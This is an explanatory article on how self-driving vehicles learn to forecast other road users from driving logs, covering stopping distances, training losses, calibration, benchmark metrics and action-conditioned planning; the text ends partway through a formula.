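# Learned prediction in self-driving vehicles and the risks of relying on it

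## What it means for a self-driving vehicle to anticipate

Learned prediction in self-driving vehicles is the use of machine learning to estimate what other road users are about to do, so that the vehicle can choose its own movements accordingly. In a self-driving (or automated) vehicle, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras, radar and often lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. These sensors show where things are now, but the computer must also predict where they will be in a few seconds. For example, it must estimate whether an oncoming car will slow down for a left turn, or whether a person at the kerb will step out. Engineers can write some of these expectations into the software by hand, but a growing share is learned from recordings of how people have driven.

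Relying on such expectations is risky because a recording shows only how road users behaved around the drivers who were there, in one place on one day. An automated vehicle meets other people under other conditions, and those people react to what it does. Engineers and regulators therefore need evidence that the learned expectations are reliable enough to base a manoeuvre on. That evidence ranges from mathematical theory to crash investigations, and the different kinds vary considerably in what they can show.

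### From sensors to steering

When a self-driving vehicle is about to turn left across oncoming traffic, in a country that drives on the right, its perception software first turns the sensor data into a list of things on and around the road: a car in the oncoming lane, 60 m away and travelling at 40 mph, a cyclist behind it, and a pedestrian waiting at the side road. The system then projects how they might move. If the oncoming car holds its speed, it will reach the junction in about 3.4 seconds, but its driver may slow down to let the vehicle turn. Planning software compares the vehicle's options (turn now, creep forward, wait) against these possible futures and picks one. Control software converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats several times a second, so the plan can change as new sensor data arrive.

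In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish two kinds of knowledge used in the projection step. The local model represents what is around the vehicle now. The domain model represents how such things move and interact, for example that cars mostly keep to their lanes or that drivers brake for a red light. Engineers may program the domain model as equations of motion and rules of the road, or train it on data.

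It helps to distinguish perception from the domain model because they fail in different ways. If the perception software mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, even excellent knowledge of cyclists won't help. If it identifies the cyclist correctly but the domain model doesn't account for cyclists riding against traffic, the projection can still be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that any system that acts on the world needs a predictive model of it. For a simple controller, engineers work out the model at design time and build its consequences into the control laws. A self-driving car has to build much of its model while driving, because no instrument can identify a cyclist as directly as a gauge measures pressure. The car has to use machine learning to interpret camera and lidar data, and in Bloomfield and Rushby's view, nobody can guarantee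 the accuracy of the result.

Not every vehicle has separate software for each step. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts the traditional pipeline of perception, prediction, planning and control with "end-to-end" designs, in which engineers train the whole system towards the final driving behaviour. Many end-to-end systems still produce recognisable intermediate outputs, such as maps of occupied space, while others go more directly from camera images to a path. Even in these more direct systems, a network that has learned to wait for oncoming cars still relies on an implicit prediction about them, which is harder to inspect because no component outputs it.

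### Why the vehicle has to project

The need for projection follows from how long a car takes to stop. At 40 mph a car covers 17.9 m every second. Suppose that half a second passes between the appearance of an obstacle and the first bite of the brakes, and that the brakes then slow the car by 6 m/s in each second. With speed $v$, delay $\rho$ and braking rate $b$, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 17.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{17.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 36 \text{ m},$$

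and the stop takes $0.5 + 17.9/6 \approx 3.5$ seconds.

In 3.5 seconds, a pedestrian walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s covers about 5 m, enough to get from the kerb to beyond the middle of the lane. An oncoming car at the same 40 mph covers 62 m. If something enters the lane less than 36 m ahead and stays there, braking alone will not prevent a collision, however quickly the sensors detect it. The decision to hold speed therefore depends on where others will be later. A vehicle that reacted only to where others are now would have to drive very slowly. At 10 mph, with the same delay and brakes, it could stop in about 4 m.

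### Why it cannot guard against every possible motion

A self-driving vehicle needs expectations about how other road users will behave, because it cannot drive in traffic and still keep out of every position they could physically reach. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) explains why. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote it while working at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and it proposes a set of formal safety rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They describe a car on a multi-lane highway with other cars on every side. Any of those cars could swerve into it, and it could rule that out only by staying in the parking lot.

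Their formula for a safe following distance shows what an assumption about others is worth. A car travels at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$ the rear car may accelerate by up to $a$; after that it brakes by at least $b_r$. The car in front brakes by at most $b_f$. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}.$$

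With a stationary car in front and no acceleration during the delay, this gives the stopping distance worked out above. If both cars are travelling at 40 mph and the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², a gap of about 16 m is enough. If the rear car has to allow for braking of any strength, the last term vanishes and the gap grows back to 36 m, the same as for a stationary car. On an open road that is just a generous distance, about two seconds' travel. In dense traffic other cars would tend to fill it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that such an assumption does not allow traffic to flow normally. They would rather have regulators set reasonable values for these limits, though the guarantee then fails to hold whenever a real driver brakes harder than the assumed limit.

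Merging and turning are harder still, because the vehicle must pass through stretches where it cannot guarantee its own safety. *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios* (2019) defines two points in a merge. Up to the "point of no return", the vehicle can still fall back to a safe state. At the "point of guaranteed arrival", it has joined the new lane and matched the speed of its traffic. Between the two, the vehicle has no fail-safe path and depends on other vehicles behaving roughly as expected. A planner that required a fail-safe path throughout would wait at the yield line until the road was empty.

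Left turns have the same structure. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) simulates a left turn in which the oncoming car may or may not yield. It also simulates overtaking, where the car in front may slow down to help or accelerate to prevent the pass. Human drivers handle such cases routinely, often by starting the manoeuvre in a way that lets them abandon it.

Robotics researchers call an extreme form of this difficulty, found among pedestrians, the "freezing robot problem". *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that cautious predictions for each person cover a wide area and together block every way forward, so the robot stops. Better prediction of each individual does not solve this. Even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would choose wide evasive moves if its software ignored that people make room for it. The same is true of a car edging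 into a queue. It needs an action-conditioned forecast, which predicts what others will do if the vehicle takes a given action.

### Where past driving enters

Driving logs are the richest source of assumptions about likely behaviour for the vehicle to act on. A log records sensor data, road layout and the tracks of all detected road users during real driving. Developers use logs to train three kinds of component.

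A *forecaster* uses the road layout and the recent movements of other road users to produce a forecast, which is a set of possible future paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. For the oncoming car in the left-turn example, it might give an 80% probability to driving straight on at constant speed and 20% to slowing down. The planning software then has to decide how to act on those probabilities.

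A *driving policy* is the function that turns the current situation into the vehicle's next action or planned path. Developers can train one by imitation learning, so that it reproduces what recorded drivers did in similar situations. Such a policy may never output a forecast, but the recorded drivers' expectations of one another still influence it through the actions it learns to copy.

A *world model*, in the sense usual in driving research, is a learned model that generates how a scene may unfold given the vehicle's actions. Guan and colleagues describe it as a change of training question, from what the expert did to what would follow from each candidate action. (Elsewhere in AI the term is looser. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, uses it for an AI system's internal representation of the world, which would take in the local and domain models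 as well.)

All of these components share the limits of the logs. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. A new city or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle can cause it, and so can the policy itself. Guan and colleagues describe how a policy that drifts slightly off the path a human would have taken reaches a position that is rare in the logs, makes a larger mistake there, and drifts further.

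Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a car will pull out, the car should pull out about one time in ten. A planner that weighs the risk of a turn against the delay of waiting depends on calibrated probabilities, most of all for rare events, where there is the least data to check them. The survey warns that world models, too, can be miscalibrated in rare cases.

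Developers test the trained components in two basic ways. An open-loop test compares a model's output with a driving log, and the output does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, which can run in a simulator or on a road, the vehicle's actions change the situation it meets next. Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, and they can give a safe path a low score because the recorded driver chose another.

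### Missed hazards and false alarms

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set down the standard vocabulary that engineers of critical computer systems use for things going wrong. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a forecaster's training logs might contain hardly any cyclists riding against the traffic. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If such a cyclist appears and the forecaster projects him onto the wrong side of the junction, that projection is an error. It leads to a failure if the vehicle pulls out in front of him, but not if he turns off into a driveway first.

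Dependability, in the same vocabulary, is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. Its attributes include safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences; reliability, the continuity of correct service; and availability, the readiness to provide it. These attributes can conflict, since keeping a vehicle parked makes it very safe but unavailable. Assurance means justifying trust with evidence and argument. This is difficult for learned components because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, training proceeds by experiment and testing can reach only a fraction of the situations a vehicle may meet.

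A vehicle may fail to expect a danger in time (a missed hazard), or it may react to a danger that was not going to arise (a false alarm). False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may cause a crash behind it. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains how this happens in a line of human drivers. Each driver reacts a little after the one in front, and the delays add up, so a car several places back may hit the car ahead of it even though the first follower stopped in time. Milder overcaution also causes problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect over-defensive driving to confuse other drivers and block traffic, and Bloomfield and Rushby point to robotaxis that have obstructed emergency responders.

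Reducing a system's false alarms usually makes it miss more real dangers, and vice versa. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of an emergency brake facing traffic that crosses the vehicle's path. The brake acts only after several consecutive sensor scans agree, which keeps false alarms down. It fired in 799 (1.12%) of 71,497 trials in which no collision was coming, but it missed 24.2% of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided. The paper justifies this balance by arguing that the brake is a last resort behind the main driving system, which should deal with most crossings first. The miss rate would be hard to justify if the brake were the vehicle's only protection.

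Counts of missed and phantom objects don't show how much each kind of error matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the braking or steering needed to avoid it, and a phantom object by the speed lost to it. In one recorded scene, the perception software missed a car ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding it by braking would have taken an extreme 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would also have avoided it. A phantom object in the same scene called for only mild braking, about 1.5 m/s², but it persisted for 24 frames, and the lost speed added up to 17.5 m/s (about 39 mph).

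Percentages per trial are also a poor guide to performance on the road, where a vehicle constantly passes harmless crossing traffic. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues for measuring false alarms per unit of driving time and whether a warning comes before each hazardous situation. It evaluated monitors of four planners this way in an open-loop test. The planners' intended paths led to a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, and false alarms occurred at a rate of the same order. An acceptable rate on the road might be one false alarm an hour, but the test included only 50 minutes of driving, which is too short to measure a rate that low.

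## How forecasts of other road users are learned from recorded traffic

Recorded traffic is convenient for training a forecaster because each recording shows what road users did next. Developers give a neural network the first few seconds of a scene, have it predict the next few, and compare the prediction with the recording, so nobody has to write out the correct answer by hand. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, describe this as the ability to "self-label" data and consider it the reason the task suits machine learning so well.

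A traffic log shows only one future for each scene. If a car slowed down and turned right, the recording does not show how likely it was to go straight instead. The network can learn probabilities only by pooling many scenes that look alike, and how well it does this depends on the details of the training method.

### From driving logs to training examples

Software first has to extract tracks from the raw sensor data in a driving log. A track records where a road user was, how fast it was moving and which way it faced, usually ten times a second. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo did this for its Open Motion Dataset, where labelling by hand would have cost too much. A detector finds the objects in each lidar scan, and a tracker links the detections that belong to the same object.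 A third network then uses each object's whole track to correct its position and size. Because this happens after the drive, the software can use larger models than a car could run, and it can use later scans to correct earlier ones. On five recorded segments that three extra people also labelled, the software's position errors were similar to those of the human labellers.

A forecaster in a moving car receives rougher tracks than those used in training, because the onboard software can't use later scans to correct them. Training on clean tracks makes it easier for the network to learn how road users behave, but it also creates a distribution shift, even when the car is driving in its home city.

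Developers then cut the logs into short windows. The network receives the earlier part of each window and has to predict the later part. Researchers use two public collections especially often. Argo AI, a self-driving company that closed in 2022, compiled one of them.

| | Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Argoverse 2 (forecasting part) |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | about 104,000 of 20 s | 250,000 of 11 s |
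| Total time | 574 hours | 763 hours |
| Distinct roads | 1,750 km | 2,220 km |
| Cities (all in the US) | 6 | 6 |
| Past given to the network | 1 s | 5 s |
| Future to predict | 8 s | 6 s |

Each Waymo training recording yields seven overlapping windows of 9.1 seconds. Both collections reserve some recordings for testing forecasters on scenes not used in training.

Neither collection is a random sample of driving. Cars go straight at a steady speed most of the time, and a network trained on little but that would learn little about anything else. To avoid this, Waymo's engineers searched a much larger store of logs for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. Wilson and colleagues scored tracks for features such as unusual motion, rare types of road user and complicated road layouts, and kept those with high scores. This selection gives the network more to learn from,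 but it changes how often each kind of event appears. If lane changes are three times as common in the collection as on the road, a forecaster whose probabilities match the collection will predict too many of them on the road. Frequencies also vary by place and season. Wilson and colleagues note that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit in winter.

### What goes into the network and what comes out

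The forecaster in *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) is a recent example of the usual design. To predict one road user, the target, it takes in four things:

- the target's own recent track;
- the tracks of up to 32 road users around it;
- the nearby lanes, as 256 short chains of points;
- the state of the closest traffic light.

The software expresses all positions relative to the target, so the network does not have to relearn the same junction for every compass direction.

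An encoder turns each track, lane piece and light into a list of 128 numbers. It then applies "attention", which updates each list with a weighted mix of the others, using weights that depend on the scene. It mixes the road users' lists first, which lets the network represent one car following or yielding to another. Lanes and lights go through a parallel stage, and a final stage combines everything. When Ettinger and colleagues added the map, the traffic lights and the interactions between road users to a simple network that had only tracks, its average error for vehicles over 8 seconds fell by about half, from 2.63 m to 1.34 m, counting only the best of six predicted paths.

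A decoder then produces the six candidate paths. In this design, it retrieves six paths that suit the situation from a library of 4,096 taken from the training data, then adjusts them to the scene. Many other forecasters start from abstract learned codes instead, which are harder for an engineer to inspect. For each candidate, the network outputs a position at every future time step, a spread around that position, and a probability for the whole path. The six probabilities add up to one.

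Some forecasters divide the ground around the vehicle into a grid and predict which cells will be occupied, rather than listing possible paths for each road user. Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, point out that such a grid can cover moving objects that the perception software failed to recognise, for which a path forecaster has no track to extend. But a grid that treats all moving objects alike misses behaviour typical of a particular kind, such as cars. Their network predicts both a general grid and a separate one for vehicles.

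### How training sets the probabilities

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the recorded future. The most direct choice treats the forecast as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one around each candidate path. Suppose the forecaster outputs $K$ candidates. Candidate $k$ has probability $p_k$, position $\hat{y}_k^{(t)}$ and spread $\Sigma_k^{(t)}$ at time step $t$, and the road user was actually at $y^{*(t)}$. The negative log-likelihood of the mixture is

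$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\!\left(y^{*(t)} \,\middle|\, \hat{y}_k^{(t)}, \Sigma_k^{(t)}\right).$$

The sum is the probability density that the forecast assigned to the path the vehicle then took. The loss is small when that density is high and grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

This loss rewards honest probabilities. *DD-MDN* (2026), a paper on forecasting human movement, notes that it is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true distribution. A case with two outcomes shows why. If a car pulls out with true frequency $q$ and the forecaster gives probability $p$, the average loss is

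$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $p=q$.

In practice, developers have trouble minimising the mixture loss. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, describe how ordinary training on it tends to end in "mode collapse", where all the candidates settle on nearly the same path. A forecast of six almost identical paths straight ahead is not much use to a car that needs to know about the possible turn. Many developers therefore use a winner-take-all loss, which for one example is

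$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WTA}} = -\log p_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \mathcal{N}\!\left(y^{*(t)} \,\middle|\, \hat{y}_{k^*}^{(t)}, \Sigma_{k^*}^{(t)}\right), \qquad k^*=\arg\min_j \lVert \hat{y}_j-y^*\rVert .$$

Here $k^*$ is the candidate closest to the recorded path. The first term raises that candidate's probability and lowers the probabilities of the others. The second term moves only that candidate towards the recorded path, so the others can still cover other manoeuvres.

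Wu and colleagues show that training with the winner-take-all loss is close to K-means, a standard method for sorting data into $K$ groups. K-means assigns each data point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The winner-take-all loss has the same solution for the paths, with each candidate ending up at the average of the recorded futures for which it was the nearest. K-means is also known to split one large cloud of points into several groups, and forecasters trained with this loss do the same. A common design generates 64 candidates, many of which are slight variations on driving straight ahead.

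The probabilities are less useful as a result, because the first term trains $p_k$ to be the chance that candidate $k$ will be the nearest one, and the cases of a common manoeuvre may be split among many candidates. Suppose that 70% of cars at a junction go straight and 30% turn right. The network covers going straight with 35 candidates at 2% each and the right turn with five at 6% each. These probabilities may all be accurate, but planning software rarely has time to consider every candidate, so developers often pass on only five or six. If they keep the five most probable, all five are right turns, and the forecast omits going straight, which is what most drivers do. Wu and colleagues add that the choice of winner is unstable, since a tiny change in the recorded path can make a neighbouring candidate the winner.

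They tried two repairs on networks that had already been through winner-take-all training. One groups neighbouring candidates and replaces each group with its probability-weighted average. In the example, adding up the probabilities within each group would bring back the 70%. The other repair retrains only the part of the network that outputs probabilities. It replaces the single winner with shares,

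$$w_k=\frac{p_k\,p(y^*\mid\hat{y}_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{z=1}^{K}p_z\,p(y^*\mid\hat{y}_z,\Sigma_z)},$$

and minimises $-\sum_k w_k\log p_k$, so that a recorded path lying between three candidates gives credit to all three. With the retrained probabilities, the five top-ranked paths of a forecaster called Wayformer had 31% less error in final position on nuScenes, a smaller public dataset. On the Waymo data the gain was only 5.7%, and the share of cases in which all five paths missed rose from 69.5% to 75.7%. Their advice to developers who know how many candidates they need is to train the network to output exactly that number.

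A related shortcut distorts probabilities more predictably. Some forecasters generate random sample paths instead of a fixed list, and their developers train them by drawing $N$ samples and scoring only the closest. *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) proves that for large $N$ the best solution under this loss is approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled to add up to one. If the true probabilities of two equally large regions are 97% and 3%, the forecaster learns about 85% and 15%. It puts extra samples in the unlikely region because occasional large errors there would add more to the loss than slightly lower precision in the likely region. A planner that treated the 15% as the true probability would brake too often. Raising the learned density to a suitable power partly corrects the distortion,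 and on recordings of highway traffic and pedestrians the corrected forecasts gave the true paths higher probability.

Other developers have changed the training to get better probabilities from the start. *TrajFlow* (2025), for example, generates all its candidate forecasts in one pass and adds a loss for ranking them correctly. The probabilities can still be too high or too low when the ranking is correct.

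### Several road users at once

The forecasts described so far are separate, or "marginal". The network may take every road user in the scene as input, but it outputs a distribution for one at a time. Planning software that needs a forecast of the whole scene then has to combine them. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap, and each has a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. Both figures are far too high, because in real traffic one driver nearly always yields to the other. The number of combinations also grows rapidly with the number of road users. With six candidates each, two road users have 36 joint futures and ten have about 60 million.

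In a joint forecast, each candidate covers the whole group, for example "the first car goes and the second waits". Ettinger and colleagues trained the same simple network to forecast pairs of interacting vehicles jointly and separately. At 3 seconds, both versions had an average error of 0.65 m, but at 8 seconds the error was 3.81 m for the joint version and 4.16 m for the separate one. This fits the idea that interaction takes time to show in the tracks. The Waymo collection labels interacting pairs for joint forecasting, and researchers test later joint forecasters such as *RetroMotion* (2025) on them.

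Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, build joint forecasts step by step, in the way that a language model writes a sentence. They divide movement into 169 "motion tokens", each of which stands for one way in which a road user's forward and sideways movement can change over the next half-second. Eight seconds for two cars then makes a sequence of 32 tokens. With $a_t^n$ for the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, $A_{<t}$ for all earlier tokens and $S$ for the scene, the probability of a joint future is

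$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\!\left(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},S\right).$$

In Seff and colleagues' model, each road user's next move depends on what everyone has done up to then, but not on what the others do in the same half-second. They justify this delay by human reaction times, because drivers generally need at least 500 milliseconds to lift their foot from the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. When the model instead predicted each path without regard to the others, the rate of collisions between predicted paths rose from 2.9% to 4.0%. Predicting step by step also lets a developer fix one vehicle's path and see how the others respond, which is one way to make an action-conditioned forecast.

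Training here maximizes the log-likelihood of the next token, with no winner-take-all step. To produce varied forecasts, the software samples many possible futures, up to 512 from each of eight separately trained copies of the network. It then sorts them into six groups and estimates a probability for each group.

This procedure can lose rare events, evidently even when the forecaster is good enough to win a competition. Seff and colleagues report that 32 samples per copy, or 256 in all, were enough to beat the previous best entry in Waymo's joint forecasting competition. An event with a probability of 0.5% is missing from 256 independent samples about 28% of the time, and when it does appear, the reduction to six groups may still remove it.

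### How researchers score a forecast

Three measures dominate the literature. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest candidate. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the corresponding distance at the last time step:

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\hat{y}_k^{(t)}-y^{*(t)}\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_{k}\lVert\hat{y}_k^{(T)}-y^{*(T)}\rVert .$$

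The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate comes close enough. In Argoverse 2, a candidate is close enough if it ends within 2 m of the true final position. Waymo sets separate limits for errors along the direction of travel, which often mean a wrong speed, and sideways errors, which may mean a wrong lane. At 8 seconds, the limits for fast-moving road users are 6 m lengthwise and 3 m sideways, and the limits for slow ones are half that.

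None of the three formulas contains $p_k$, so a forecaster that gives the right path a probability of 1% scores as well as one that gives it 90%, provided the path is on the list. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge this about minADE, and show that the score keeps improving as the forecaster outputs more candidates, whatever their quality. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting the paths of drones, observes that most forecasters that output several candidates are still scored by best-of-$K$ errors or measures of diversity.

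Some measures use the probabilities. Waymo's mean average precision (mAP) penalises a forecaster for giving high confidence to paths that turn out wrong, and a variant called brier-minFDE adds a penalty when the best path had a low probability. These measures can rank forecasters differently from those that ignore the probabilities. On the Waymo data, one version of the *Recall to Predict* forecaster had a lower minADE than an established competitor, MTR++ (0.55 m against 0.59 m), but a much worse mAP (0.29 against 0.44, where higher is better). Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute the low mAP mainly to the part of their network that outputs the probabilities, which they describe as uncalibrated.

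Even mAP only partly checks calibration, though Ettinger and colleagues present it as a measure of calibration quality. It depends on how the confidences rank the predictions, so dividing every probability by six would leave the score unchanged, but it could change whether a planner makes the car brake.

### From a forecast to a decision

One standard way to use a forecast is to give each possible outcome a cost and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If $C(a,\hat{y}_k)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the other road user follows path $k$, the planner picks

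$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,C(a,\hat{y}_k).$$

Suppose a car waiting in a side road may pull out in front of an automated vehicle. Braking always prevents the collision but causes 1 unit of harm, through discomfort, delay and the risk of being hit from behind. Driving on causes no harm if the car stays put and 100 units if it pulls out, because the two then collide. If the car pulls out with probability $p$, driving on has an expected harm of $100p$, so the vehicle should brake whenever $p$ exceeds 1%.

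Now suppose the forecaster gives a 0.5% chance that the car will pull out, when cars in such situations actually pull out 3% of the time. The planner correctly calculates from this forecast an expected cost of 0.5 for driving on, against 1 for braking, so it drives on. The true expected cost of driving on is 3. Over a thousand such encounters, the vehicle would have 30 collisions at a total cost of 3,000, while braking every time would have a total cost of 1,000.

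Correcting the probability from 0.5% to 3% would not change the minADE score, because the score depends only on the distance to the closest candidate path. The dangerous path was already among the candidates, so the software finds a good match when the car pulls out, and it finds an equally good one when the car stays put. The correction would improve the log-likelihood, but only slightly. In the two-outcome version, the average loss is 0.164 at the wrong probability and 0.135 at the right one. If one test scene in a hundred is of this kind, the error raises the overall average by about 0.0003, which a small improvement in predicting ordinary cars could easily offset.

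How much a wrong probability matters depends on the braking threshold. If the forecaster had given 10% instead of 3%, its error would have been larger in percentage points but harmless, because the vehicle would have braked either way. Counting a collision as only 100 times worse than braking also understates the harm of a serious crash. If a collision counts as 10,000 times worse, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and developers would need tens of thousands of similar encounters to find out whether the true frequency is above or below it.

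*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) reports a real case like this one, comparing the same planner with two forecasters in a scene where a nearby car might turn right. One forecaster was poorly calibrated and failed to predict the turn, and the planner produced a jerky path that did not account for the risk. The other assigned the turn a higher probability as the car approached the junction, and the planner avoided the places where the car was likely to be. This single scene shows how a forecasting error can affect the plan, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

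Assigning too much probability to unlikely paths leads to false alarms. Wu and colleagues warn that a vehicle can brake abruptly in normal traffic when its forecast contains a long list of improbable futures without a meaningful ranking.

One remedy is to correct the forecast after training. In conformal prediction, developers measure a forecaster's errors on recordings it has not seen, then draw a region around each predicted position large enough to have contained the true position in, say, 95% of those cases. The planner then keeps the vehicle out of that region. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) objects that this requires much more data, which real datasets are often too small to provide, and does not improve the underlying forecast. The paper proposes enforcing calibration during training instead. Both methods calibrate against recorded traffic, so distribution shift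 makes the calibration less reliable.

The expected-cost formula also uses the same $p_k$ for every action $a$. In the example, the chance that the car pulls out stays at 3% whether or not the automated vehicle brakes, although a driver who sees it slowing down may well take that as an invitation to pull out.

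## How the effects of the vehicle's own actions are learned

A forecast that stays the same whatever the vehicle does can lead the planner to the wrong choice. Suppose an automated vehicle wants to merge in front of another car. Waiting for a later gap causes 2 units of delay. Starting the merge causes no delay if the other driver makes room, but 5 units if he doesn't, because the vehicle then has to brake and pull back. In recordings of similar traffic, the car behind such a gap slows down only 30% of the time, since in most recordings nobody was trying to merge. Based on that figure, merging has an expected delay of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units, so the vehicle waits. But if 80% of drivers make room once a vehicle signals and starts to move over, the expected delay is only 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, and the vehicle should merge.

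The planner therefore needs probabilities and paths that depend on its own action $a$:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(a)\,C\big(a,\hat{y}_k(a)\big).$$

Developers use four methods to learn this dependence, or to learn to drive well without calculating it.

| Method | Input | Training target | How the vehicle decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned forecast | The scene and a stated path for the vehicle | What the other road users did in the log | A planner compares the forecasts for several paths |
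| Imitation learning | The scene | What the recorded driver did | It follows the policy's output |
| World model | The scene so far and the vehicle's next action | What the sensors recorded next | A planner can compare generated futures, or developers can use them to train and test a policy |
| Reinforcement learning | A simulated scene | The highest total reward | It follows the policy's output |

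### What the logs contain and lack

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) notes that driving logs consist mostly of steady driving in lane and rarely show drivers influencing one another. Crashes are much rarer. A press release from the British developer Wayve, reprinted by Automotive World, gives the US rate as about one crash per 535,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, the 1,337 hours in the two public collections described earlier would cover about 40,000 miles. At the ordinary crash rate, the chance that they contain at least one crash is about 7%. Only 0.064% of US crashes involve hitting a tree, or about one per 840 million miles.

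Near-crashes are scarce in driving logs. More driving will eventually record more of them, but it does much less to show the results of actions that drivers avoided. A driver who sees an oncoming car approaching fast does not turn across its path, so the log never shows whether that car would have braked. Logs also contain far more successful merges than merges that the other driver refused to allow.

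### Action-conditioned forecasts

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) made action-conditioned forecasting a task in its own right. Its network makes the forecast in a single pass, whereas MotionLM builds a scene step by step. The network receives the recent movements of everyone in the scene, the map, and a "query" (a future path for one vehicle). It outputs possible paths, with probabilities, for up to 20 vehicles over the next 15 seconds.

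In training, the query is the path that the querying vehicle actually took in the log, and the target is what the other vehicles did. The developers left out the query in 5% of the examples so that the network could also make forecasts without one. The logs covered 18 years of continuous driving.

Adding the query reduced the probability-weighted error by about 10%, from 3.49 m to 3.14 m. The error of the best of six paths fell by only 3%, so the query mostly improved the probabilities, which a planner needs. But the test queries were also paths that drivers had taken, partly in response to the other car, so the gain does not show that the network has learned how an action would affect the other car.

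Tolstaya and colleagues also used the network to measure influence. If vehicle A plans path $s^A$, its influence on vehicle B is the difference between the forecasts for B with and without that plan:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int p(s^B\mid s^A)\,\log\frac{p(s^B\mid s^A)}{p(s^B)}\,ds^B .$$

Vehicle A's influence on vehicle B can be measured by how much A's plan changes the forecast for B. The measure is zero if the plan does not change the forecast, and large if a lane change by A would probably make B brake. Developers can average it over A's likely plans and use the resulting score to search logs for the rare scenes in which drivers affect each other.

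A planner may want to consider hundreds of slightly different paths, and a separate forecast for each would take too long. INTERACT, a design by researchers at Bosch and two German universities, relies on the assumption that other drivers respond to what a vehicle is evidently trying to do and hardly notice small differences in how it does it. It plans in four steps:

1. The planner combines the vehicle's lane and the neighbouring lanes with five target speeds, then selects five clearly different paths, called anchors, each 4 seconds long.
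2. A forecaster called SMART, which works much like MotionLM, predicts how the other road users would respond to each anchor. At every step, the software overwrites the vehicle's own predicted movement with the one in the anchor, so SMART needs no retraining.
3. An optimiser adjusts each anchor in ten rounds. It tries 24 variants per round and bases the next round on the best six.
4. The vehicle follows the adjusted path with the highest score.

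For anchor $i$, with forecast $\hat{Y}_i$, the optimiser looks for the steering and acceleration commands $u$ that maximise

$$J_i(u)=S\big(u,\hat{Y}_i\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert (x_t,y_t)-(x_t^i,y_t^i)\big\rVert .$$

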